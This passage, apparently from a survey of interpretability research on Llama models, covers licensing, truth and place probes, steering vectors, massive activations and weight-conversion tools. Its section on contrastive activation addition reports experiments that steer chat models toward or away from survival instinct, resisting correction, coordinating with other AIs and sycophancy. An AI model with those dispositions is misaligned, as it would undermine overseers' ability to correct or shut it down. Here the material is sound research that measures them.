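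It is much less certain whether the SAE is a derivative work, a term the licence doesn't define. US copyright law describes a derivative work as one based on an existing work, such as a translation or an adaptation. The SAE arguably fits this description, since its features have meaning only inside Llama 3.1 8B and the laboratory trained it to reproduce that model's activations. But the SAE can't write text or replace Llama, and it contains none of Llama's code or weights. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all, because an automatic training process sets their values.

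Meta distinguishes a derivative work, which is "built on or incorporates" Llama, from a model trained with Llama's help. For example, a model trained on synthetic text from Llama 3.1 405B needs "Llama" in its name but not the "Built with Llama" label. A sparse autoencoder falls between the two. It is trained on Llama's internal activations and is useless without Llama, but it doesn't incorporate the model.

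Goodfire took the cautious view and states on its model page that users accept the Llama 3.3 licence by using the SAE. One company's choice doesn't settle the legal question, but the laboratory could easily do the same by attaching the agreement and adding the label to its own page. Most users would have to accept Meta's terms anyway, because applying the SAE means running Llama. The question matters more to someone who wants to analyse only the SAE's matrices, or to a laboratory that wants to release them under a standard open source licence with no further conditions.

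A laboratory can publish descriptions written by Llama without attaching the licence agreement, because Meta's definition of "Llama Materials" covers the models, code and documentation but not the outputs. The acceptable-use policy prohibits passing off Llama's outputs as human-generated, but a note that Llama wrote the descriptions is enough to comply.

Another group might later train an automatic labelling model on these descriptions. If the group has accepted the Llama licence and publishes its model, the model's name must start with "Llama". A group that has downloaded only the descriptions may never have accepted the licence, so it is doubtful that the rule applies to that group. If the laboratory also runs a website where visitors can steer Llama using the SAE, the website contains Llama and must include both the agreement and the label.

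The same project would be riskier with Llama 2 or the original Llama 3. Their licences prohibit using them to improve another "large language model", which an SAE clearly isn't. But in its FAQ, Meta describes the ban as covering the training of any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise". On that reading, training the SAE would break the licence, and training a linear probe might too. The wording of the licences favours the researcher, and the FAQ isn't part of either agreement.

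### Gated access on Hugging Face

Meta's official Llama pages on Hugging Face are gated. Besides accepting the licence terms, users must log in, agree to share their contact details with Meta, and receive approval before they can download the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a model's publisher can approve requests automatically or review them individually. Approval applies to individual users, not whole organisations, so each student in a class needs separate approval.

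In the forum thread *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*, a user who had repeatedly been refused access complained that the process lacked transparency for people who want the models for education. Another user replied that Hugging Face probably doesn't intervene, because the model's publisher decides. A reply in *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* also says that Meta employees decide these requests by hand. Approval through Meta's own website doesn't necessarily give a researcher access on Hugging Face. Shao, who was trying to use Llama for academic research, describes this problem in *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*. These posts don't show how often requests are refused.

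A researcher who is refused access on Hugging Face can look for an unofficial copy. The community licences let users redistribute the weights and don't require them to restrict access to their copies, so someone who has the weights may post them openly along with the agreement and notice. A person can also accept the licence by using the model, which suggests that the refusal doesn't prohibit them from using another copy. However, two unofficial copies of LLaMA-7B behaved differently in 2023. Researchers can publish a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) for each weight file so that readers can check whether their own files match.

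Gating also makes it harder to share an experiment. One line of Python can download Llama 3.1 8B if the computer has an access token from an approved account. The token works like a password, so the researcher can't include it in a public script. According to Dell Enterprise Hub, a catalogue of models hosted with Hugging Face, users can request access only through a browser. Each reader has to submit a request, wait for approval, create a token and add it to their computer before the script will run. A reviewer who wants to remain anonymous must still give contact details to Meta. With Pythia, the same script would work immediately and without an account.

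The gate on the Llama 3.2 vision models also enforces the EU limit. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, quotes a notice on the models' Hugging Face pages that Meta has disallowed access in the EU.

Even approved users may find that Meta no longer offers a model. Llama 3.1 70B has disappeared from Meta's download service, and the company's FAQ recommends Llama 3.3 70B as a better-performing replacement. The newer model doesn't help a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment, because it has different weights, and SAEs and steering vectors made for the old model may not work on it. Meta also released Llama 3.3 70B only as a chat model.

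### The dispute over the words "open source"

Mark Zuckerberg presented Llama 2 as open source when Meta released it in July 2023. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the most widely used definition of the term, disagrees. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it accused Meta of "open washing" and of trying to redefine open source for its own benefit.

OSI's definition requires a licence to treat all people and groups alike and to allow use for any purpose. The Llama licences meet neither requirement, because the 700 million user threshold and the EU limit exclude particular users, and the acceptable-use policy excludes particular purposes. OSI's definition doesn't allow even a ban on criminal use, since the law already deals with crime.

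In October 2024, OSI also published a definition of open source AI. It requires the parameters, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama would not meet this definition even with no restrictions on its use. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no information about the data Meta used to train Llama 3.1. For interpretability research, this is arguably a bigger problem than the licence, because when a probe or feature responds to a sentence, researchers can't check whether the model saw that sentence during training.

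A Meta spokesperson told The Verge in 2024 that the company disagreed with OSI's new definition of open source AI, and that there was no single definition because older ones didn't capture the complexity of current models. Meta is more careful in its FAQ. Under the question "Are Llama models open source?", it says only that it uses a bespoke commercial licence that balances open access with protections against misuse. That description is accurate, and by using it Meta tacitly admits that the licence isn't a standard open source one. Lambert similarly called Llama 2 "not a fully open source system" but a much more open release than others.

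Researchers who want simpler terms can use EleutherAI's Pythia or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. Both are released under Apache 2.0, an open source licence that allows any use and mainly requires people who redistribute the work to keep its notices. Both developers also published their training data. Alibaba used the same licence for the open-weight Qwen3 models in 2025, but not for every earlier model. Qwen2.5 3B is for non-commercial use only, and the 72B model requires permission above 100 million monthly users. Google released the first three generations of Gemma under its own terms, which include a list of prohibited uses that users must pass on to anyone who receives the model. Those terms do define a derivative. The definition covers models trained on Gemma's outputs or internal representations to perform similarly to Gemma, which an SAE doesn't do, but it also covers "works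 based on Gemma", so an SAE might still count. Whether an SAE is a derivative has little practical effect under Apache 2.0, because the licence has no naming rule or use policy for derivatives.

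## Findings made on Llama 2, 2023 to 2024

After Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, researchers could run the same experiment on models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and see whether a result was clearer in larger models. They could also find a direction in a base model's activations and test it on the chat version. Within a few months, groups had used these models to study how a language model represents places, dates and truth, how to steer its behaviour, and whether Llama 2 works internally in English.

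### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether a model trained only to predict text learns where places are and when things happened, or just a large collection of associations between words. To find out, they tried to extract a map from the model. They collected the names and coordinates of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. They also collected 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 newspaper headlines with their publication dates.

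They ran every name through the base models and saved the residual stream at the name's last token after each layer. For "Los Angeles", this gives a vector of 4,096 numbers per layer in the 7B model and 8,192 in the 70B model. Let A be a matrix with one such vector in each row, and Y a matrix with the true coordinates. The probe is the matrix W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and it has an exact solution:

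W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The penalty λ‖W‖² discourages large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual names. Gurnee and Tegmark then used W to predict the coordinates of places left out of the training set. They scored the predictions with R², which is 0 if the probe does no better than always guessing the average location and 1 if every prediction is exact. The table gives the scores for a layer 60% of the way through each model.

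| Names | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Places in New York were hardest to locate, probably because few people write about most of the city's schools and bridges. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network of 256 neurons raised the 70B model's world score only from 0.911 to 0.926, so the linear probe already recovered nearly everything the network could. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably. Gurnee and Tegmark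 also probed six Pythia models, which did much worse. They suspected this was because Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

A high score doesn't prove that the model has a map, because the probe learns from true coordinates and could supply the geography itself. Suppose Llama 2 only records which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could multiply each direction by the latitude of that country's centre and add up the results. It would put every Italian city in the middle of Italy and still score well.

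To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on data that left out one country, then used them to locate that country's cities. They defined the error for each city as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the city's true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned the features explicitly, and accepted that it could still be using a hierarchy of yes-or-no features for regions that cross borders. Leaving out a whole century had much less effect on predicted dates, raising the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119.

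Gurnee and Tegmark also acknowledged that a model may not use the information a probe finds, which is the usual objection to probes. To address this, they looked for individual neurons whose weights resembled the probe's directions and changed their activations. In the 7B model, holding one such neuron in layer 19 at different values changed the decade the model predicted when it completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". When they set another neuron to zero, the model became much worse at predicting "Europe" after text describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes there. A third neuron mattered most for predicting the codes that classify climates. These results suggest that the model uses some information about time and place, but a few neurons are not enough to show that it has a map, and Gurnee and Tegmark did not claim to have shown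 that it reasons with one.

Two months later, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) objected in *More than Correlation* that nobody had connected the spatial representations to the model's behaviour. They trained similar probes on two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and edited the activations for a city so that the location the probe read from them became more or less accurate. The models' predictions of the city's country improved or worsened accordingly. The Llama 2 result needed this kind of test, but Chen and colleagues did not run it on Llama 2. They also pointed out that squared error, which is usually used to train such probes, treats 180° east and 180° west as opposite ends of the world, although they are the same line.

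### True and false statements

In the same month, Tegmark and Samuel Marks looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Earlier truth probes were controversial. One group had shown that a probe trained on ordinary statements could fail on statements containing the word "not", so it had probably learned something that only correlates with truth. The work on Inference-Time Intervention had used questions designed to mislead. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) instead used simple statements that Llama 2 was very likely to understand, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also negated statements with "not" and joined pairs with "and" or "or".

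Marks and Tegmark first had to find where the model might store whether a statement is true. They gave the 13B model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran a second prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and copied its residual stream into the first run, one token and one layer at a time. Copying changed the answer at three places in the text. One was the city's name, where it probably changed which city the model represented. Another was the end of the prompt, where the activations already contained the model's next word. The third was the end of the statement, at its last word and the full stop. They concluded that the model may collect information about the whole statement there, and they took their readings at the full stop.

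To find the direction, they averaged the activations for true statements and subtracted the average for false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

The usual alternative to subtracting averages is logistic regression, which looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups. Marks and Tegmark argued that this can give a misleading direction. If another property of the statements overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression tilts the direction away from that property. The tilted direction classifies well but no longer matches the direction in which the model encodes truth. Subtracting averages avoids the tilt if the other property is equally common among true and false statements.

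When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations for the 7B Llama 2 model, statements about numbers clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that larger models represent more abstract properties.

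The opposite directions in the 13B model suggest training probes on both statements and their negations. A model might represent how closely two things are associated, such as Beijing and China. That association would be strong in both the true statement "Beijing is in China" and the false statement "Beijing is not in China", so a probe trained on both kinds of statement can't rely on it. Marks and Tegmark found that such training generally helped probes work on new topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

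The truth probes were also tested to see whether they were only detecting probable text. True statements are often more probable than false ones, but this pattern fails in sentences containing "not". After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, though it makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between probability and truth was −0.89. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true from false on some sets of negated statements, so the truth probes must have detected something more than probability.

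Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the direction affects what the model says. They gave it statements about Spanish words in the same format as before, and added θ to the activations at the end of false statements or subtracted it at the end of true ones. The score compares the change with the normal gap between true and false statements. For example, suppose the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE averages 0.60 for true statements and −0.40 for false ones, and adding θ raises the second figure to 0.45. The score is

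(0.45 − (−0.40)) / (0.60 − (−0.40)) = 0.85

A score of 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements just like true ones. Each cell below gives the score for making false statements seem true, then the score for making true ones seem false.

| Training statements | Method | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.61, 1.00 |
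| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of averages | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| "Larger than" only | Difference of averages | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of averages | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.27 |

None of these directions came from statements about Spanish words, so the high scores are good evidence that the model uses something the topics share. Subtracting averages worked much better than logistic regression in the 13B model, though the two methods classified about equally well.

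The last row complicates the claim that this something is truth. A direction for likely text often failed to classify true statements, but it still moved the 13B model 70% of the way from "false" to "true". Marks and Tegmark suggested that this was because likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish set, but they couldn't fully explain the effect. A strong effect on the output is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents truth. They also acknowledged that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate what is true from what people commonly believe, and that they had studied only Llama 2.

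Later work has narrowed the claim further. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict whether a model's answer to a question was correct. Classifiers trained on different tasks had little in common, and a classifier trained on one task did not work on others. Marks and Tegmark had explicitly excluded correct question-answering from what they meant by truth, so this challenges their claim less than the title suggests. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) bears more directly on Marks and Tegmark's result. It found that truth directions change considerably from layer to layer, appear earlier for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and shift when the prompt simply asks the model to judge correctness. A probe trained in one setting therefore can't serve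 as a general lie detector.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, gives a plausible account of how such a direction could form. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. In such data, the truth of the text so far helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line.

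### Steering the chat models

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed studying concepts such as honesty and power-seeking as patterns across many neurons, instead of building up an explanation from individual parts. They borrowed the idea from cognitive neuroscience and applied it to Llama 2's chat models, among others. A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, divides the method into reading, which extracts a direction from contrasting inputs, and control, which uses that direction to steer the model. A weakness of the method is that the direction can also capture unrelated differences between the contrasting inputs.

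*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by using prompts that differ in a single letter. (Many papers cite the work under Nina Panickssery's earlier surname, Rimsky.) Its prompts are multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other its opposite. One question asks whether the model consents to being changed to use more slang. The prompt ending in "A" accepts the change, and the one ending in "B" refuses it.

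For each question, they recorded the residual stream at the answer letter in both prompts and subtracted one vector from the other. The steering vector is the average of these differences over all N questions:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, opposite answer)]

Here is a small example with three questions and activations of only three numbers.

| Question | With the behaviour | Opposite | Difference |
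|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (3, 5, 0) | (0, 4, 1) | (3, 1, −1) |
| 3 | (1, 3, 5) | (0, 4, 3) | (1, −1, 2) |
| Average | | | (2, 0, 0) |

The first number is higher with the behaviour in every pair, so the difference remains after averaging. The other two rise in some pairs and fall in others, so their differences cancel out. The effect of the answer letter also cancels out, but only if "A" shows the behaviour about as often as "B" does. If "A" shows it more often, v partly represents answering "A". To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations at every token after the user's prompt. A multiplier of 1 changes an activation of (1, 2, −1) to (3, 2, −1), and a multiplier of −1 changes it to (−1, 2, −1).

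Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on the 7B and 13B chat models. Steering worked best at around layer 13 in the 7B model and layers 14 and 15 in the 13B model. The scores below are for layer 13 of the 13B model. Each score is the average probability, over 50 new questions, that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
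|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accepting correction or changes | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Most of these effects are large, and they often added to the effect of an instruction. Telling the model to accept correction raised its score for doing so from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector as well raised it to 0.93. The exception was sycophancy, which fell slightly when its vector was added, although Panickssery and colleagues say that their method consistently steered all seven behaviours.

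The vectors also affected free-form answers. When asked about eating only dessert for every meal, the 7B model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. The results were again uneven. When GPT-4 scored the 7B model's written answers, a multiplier of 1 raised the average score for preferring immediate rewards from 1.65 to 4.38 but left the average for refusal at 4.62. Larger multipliers made the text worse.

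To check whether steering had side effects, Panickssery and colleagues gave the 13B model a two-option version of the MMLU test. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, depending on the vector. The 0.57 came from subtracting the hallucination vector, which a developer might well want to do. They described this as no significant effect, but a drop from 0.63 to 0.57 is noticeable when guessing gives 0.50.

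Because both the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B were available, Panickssery and colleagues could compute steering vectors from the base model and add them to the chat model. The steering still worked, especially between layers 10 and 15, and vectors from the two models were also most alike in roughly these layers. Chat training had apparently left much of the representation in place.

Steering proved less dependable in later tests than the averages suggest. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that the size of the effect varies widely between sets of questions. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in others, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the questions and not only in Llama 2. But consistency within a set often differed between models, possibly because each model picks up different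 irrelevant cues from the same questions.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of the problem to disagreement among the training pairs. Agreement here is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. In the small example above, the three similarities are 0.89, 0.90 and 0.41, for an average of 0.74, which hides the third pair's poor agreement. Training sets with higher agreement produced vectors that had larger effects and pushed the model the wrong way less often. The lengths of the differences mattered much less. Researchers can compute this average before steering, which gives them an easy way to spot vectors that may fail.

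Refusal has since become its own research topic, and several groups have studied directions linked to it in the activations of Llama 2 and other chat models.

### A few enormous activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of numbers in Llama 2's residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest and appear in the same places whatever the text is about. These numbers affect nearly every method described so far. Sun and colleagues called a number massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median.

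| Model | Two largest values | Median | Positions in the vector | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415 and 2533 | The first token, and the first full stop or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100 and 4743 | The first token only |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070 and 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" |

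In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. For a short text, a layer's output might contain 40,000 numbers, of which at most four are massive.

Sun and colleagues tested what the values do by changing them at the layer where they first appear. One measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. When they set the four massive values in the 7B model to zero, perplexity on Wikipedia text went from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. When they replaced the massive values with their averages over 100 texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. The 13B model showed the same pattern. The model depends on these values, but they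 carry almost no information about the text, so they act like constants built into the network.

The rescaling step before each attention block helps explain how this works. Suppose a token's vector has values of 2,600 and 1,500 in two dimensions and about 0.2 in the other 4,094. Its root mean square is about 47, so after RMSNorm the two large values are about 55 and 32, and the others are only about 0.004. Every token with massive activations therefore gives the attention heads nearly the same input, whatever word it stands for. The heads give most of their attention to these tokens and so add nearly the same vector each time. When the 7B model processed "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the combined vector contributed by "Summer" and the first full stop was almost identical for all the later tokens.

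Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by training small GPT-2 models in which each attention head had an extra key and value that did not depend on the text. These models performed as well as ordinary ones and developed no massive activations. The researchers did not repeat the experiment at the scale of Llama 2.

Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in Llama 3 and outside the Llama family, in Mistral, Phi-2, MPT, Falcon, OPT and GPT-2. The activations mostly stayed in place when a developer turned a base model into a chat model. The results for Llama 2 70B, where the largest values exceeded 15,000, are in some doubt because the paper lists the model with 60 layers and 6,656 numbers per token, which are the dimensions of the 33B model from the first LLaMA release. This may be only a mistake in the list.

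Researchers have since found that the pattern varies between models. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 20B has massive activations at the first token, whereas Gemma 7B reaches a similar imbalance by starting with large vectors at every token and shrinking all but the first. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the sudden appearance of massive activations to one MLP, which produces them when a single number in its input passes a threshold.

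Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, argue that the massive values and the concentrated attention occur together largely because modern transformers rescale the vector before each block. When they changed this design, the two no longer occurred together. In their account, the massive values act as constants for the whole model, while the concentrated attention makes individual heads favour nearby tokens. The 2024 finding that the values behave like constants still holds, but their link to attention depends more on the architecture than it first seemed.

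Massive activations can mislead researchers who read or edit Llama's internal states. Setting the first token's whole vector to zero badly damages the model, which might lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the token held important information about the text. Cosine similarity between two vectors can depend almost entirely on two of their 4,096 numbers. A plot showing that a head attends mainly to the first token may not show what the head does with the text. Marks and Tegmark took their truth readings at the full stop that ends a statement, and in Llama 2 7B that token has massive activations. This could have contributed to the weaker results for that model, though its smaller size may be enough to explain them.

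Sparse autoencoders are especially vulnerable, because researchers train and grade them on how much of the activations' variance they reproduce. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 97% of the variance in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B lies along a single direction, which comes from the massive activations. An autoencoder can reproduce this direction almost perfectly and earn a high score while doing poorly on everything else. If w is the share of variance along that direction, then

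unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w)

When w is 0.97, an autoencoder that explains 99.5% of the total misses about 17% of the 3% not included in w. Delisle and Tan measured a more extreme case in Qwen 2.5 7B, where their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total and missed 33% of the corresponding remainder.

Leaving out the first token solves most of the problem in Llama 3.1 8B, where the share falls from 97% to 3%. It would not be enough in Llama 2 7B, which also has massive values at the first full stop or line break. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share stays at 99.7% even without the first token. As a more general remedy, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction from the activations before training the autoencoder and add it back to the output afterwards.

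## How TransformerLens and nnsight came to support Llama

To read or change an activation in Llama, a researcher needs access to the model's intermediate computations. PyTorch, the framework that runs Hugging Face's version of Llama, provides hooks for this, but the researcher must still find the right part of the model, write a function for it, and remove the hook afterwards. Two free libraries, TransformerLens and nnsight, handle most of these steps. TransformerLens rebuilt every model in one common implementation with a named hook at each notable point, while nnsight wraps the developer's own PyTorch code without changing it. Rebuilding the models made each new Llama release slower to support and could introduce conversion errors, and in April 2026 TransformerLens switched to wrapping as well.

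### One implementation for every model

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, originally called EasyTransformer, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. In a note on the project page, he recalls that there was excellent free software for using and training models but very little for examining their internals. He based much of the interface on Garcon, a tool Anthropic's researchers used in-house. He intended TransformerLens for small models, and argued that many open problems could be studied with models small enough to run in an online notebook.

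TransformerLens' *Getting Started* describes the single implementation as a significant design decision. It lets code written for one model work on another. In Hugging Face's code, the sixth layer is `transformer.h[5]` in GPT-2 and `model.layers[5]` in Llama. In TransformerLens, the residual stream entering that layer is `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` in both. A search for induction heads written for GPT-2 small can run on Llama once the researcher changes the model's name. But one program has to cover many slightly different designs, which makes it hard to read. Someone also had to add each new architecture by hand.

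Unlike GPT-2, Llama uses RMSNorm, rotary position encoding and a gated MLP, and later versions also use grouped-query attention. The library's common implementation had to reproduce each of these exactly, and then the library had to convert Meta's parameters to fit it.

### Converting the weights

The conversion first renames and reshapes the matrices. Hugging Face stores the query weights of all 32 heads in a layer of Llama 3 8B as one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. TransformerLens splits this into 32 matrices of 4,096 by 128, one per head, so that researchers can study each head separately. The keys and values have only eight matrices each. If the conversion splits the large matrix in the wrong places, every head receives a mixture of other heads' parameters.

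The second step is to fold the normalization's learned constants into the next matrix. If x̂ is the vector after RMSNorm has rescaled it, γ the list of constants and W the next matrix, then

W(γ ∘ x̂) = (W diag(γ)) x̂

so the library can replace W with W diag(γ) and drop γ from the normalization. For example, suppose x̂ is (1.4, 0.2), γ is (2, 0.5), and one row of W is (3, 4). The original model computes 3 × 2.8 + 4 × 0.1 = 8.8. After folding, the row is (6, 2), and 6 × 1.4 + 2 × 0.2 is also 8.8. The model's output doesn't change, but each entry of the new row now gives the full effect of one entry of x̂. Someone who used the original row without γ would get 5.0 instead. This matters for the logit lens and for working out how much each layer raised the score of "Paris", because both multiply parts of the residual stream by the output matrix.

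The third step, centring, subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream, so that the numbers each layer adds to a token's vector sum to zero. This doesn't affect GPT-2's output, because the next normalization step subtracts the mean anyway. Llama's RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so centring would change the model's output. For example, centring turns the vector (5, 1, 3) into (2, −2, 0). GPT-2's normalization gives the same result for both, but RMSNorm turns the first into about (1.46, 0.29, 0.88) and the second into about (1.22, −1.22, 0). A conversion of Llama therefore has to leave this step out.

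Centring the output matrix is safe in both families because it subtracts the same number from every token's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scores do change, so researchers who compare raw scores between two programs need to know whether both centre the matrix.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who developed nnsight, measured how long four libraries took to load Llama 3.1 8B on a machine with H100 GPUs. TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds and the other three took between 4.5 and 6.0, a gap the researchers attributed to TransformerLens's weight conversion. Once the model was in memory, all four took about a third of a second to swap activations in a batch of 32 prompts, so the choice of library hardly affects the speed of an experiment that runs for hours.

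### When Llama support arrived

The first LLaMA was awkward to support because Meta didn't host it on Hugging Face. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained` module has a list of models not available there, which contains only the four original LLaMA sizes. Users had to supply converted weights themselves, and the unofficial copies did not all behave alike.

TransformerLens supported Llama 2 before version 1.11, which repaired that support. According to the release notes, copied on the software security company Safety's page *Transformer-lens*, version 1.11 also requires PyTorch 2.1.1. That PyTorch version came out in November 2023, so the repair arrived roughly four months or more after Llama 2's release.

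| Version | Change for Llama |
|---|---|
| 1.11 | Corrects numerical errors in Llama 2 |
| 1.13 | Loads Llama 2 directly from Hugging Face and adds Code Llama 7B |
| 1.14 | Adds folding for RMSNorm |
| 1.16 | Adds Llama 3 and Llama 2 70B, loads Llama in 4-bit form, and corrects an option for editing heads under grouped-query attention |
| 2.8.1 | Corrects a bug in newer Llama models |

Volunteers made many of these changes. The notes for version 1.16, also copied by Safety, credit joelburget with Llama support and sheikheddy with the 70B chat model. Version 1.16 can't be older than Llama 3, so it dates from April 2024 at the earliest. By then, TransformerLens had added Qwen, Mistral 7B, Phi and Gemma, so it supported Llama only shortly before Llama's main competitors.

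### How a conversion error can enter a result

Before version 1.11, the scores that TransformerLens computed for Llama 2 could be wrong by around 1. The fix reduced the error to around 0.0001. An error of 1 can change which answer the model favors. If Meta's model scores "Paris" 0.5 higher than "Lyon", "Paris" is about 1.65 times as likely. If the converted copy scores "Paris" 1 too low, "Lyon" becomes about 1.65 times as likely instead, and a researcher would be explaining an answer that Llama 2 doesn't give. An error of this size probably wouldn't hide a strong effect, such as a steering vector that reverses most answers, but it might hide a small difference between two attention heads.

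The problem returned with Llama 3.3 70B. A user reported that the model did not work in TransformerLens, according to Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open source projects. The report's label, "implementation-inaccuracy", suggests that the library loaded the model but didn't reproduce its computations closely enough.

Rotary position encoding is one place where such an error could go unnoticed. It treats each query and key as 64 pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. When Meta extended Llama 3.1 to longer texts, it slowed the slowest rotations by a factor of eight. For example, one pair turns about 0.0005 radians per token in Llama 3 and an eighth of that in Llama 3.1.

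If a library loads Llama 3.1's parameters but keeps Llama 3's rotation speeds, it miscalculates attention between distant tokens. For a query and key that would match in this pair at the same position, the pair's contribution to the attention score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them. At a distance of ten tokens, the correct cosine and the library's are both almost exactly 1, so a check on a ten-token prompt would not reveal the error. At 2,000 tokens, the cosine should be 0.99, but the library gets 0.54. A researcher studying how heads retrieve a sentence from much earlier in a document would measure too little attention to it and might conclude that the heads don't attend that far back.

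Such errors also affected other models. Release notes copied by Safety for another version include a change to make TransformerLens match Hugging Face's GPT-2 exactly, although the library was designed for GPT-2. Mixture-of-experts models are even more sensitive. According to TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page, a tiny numerical difference can make the routing network pick a different expert, which changes the final scores by much more. The page gives a typical error of 0.002 for Mixtral at half precision. The same mechanism could affect Llama 4.

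The obvious safeguard is to run the same text through the converted and original models and compare every score, including on long texts. TransformerLens 2.8.1, which fixed the bug in newer Llama models, also included a notebook for comparing models this way, according to Safety.

### Wrapping the original code

nnsight runs the developer's own code, so it needs no conversion. Once Hugging Face's Transformers library can load a version of Llama, nnsight can usually open it too, and the output is the same as in an ordinary run. It also works on PyTorch networks that aren't language models.

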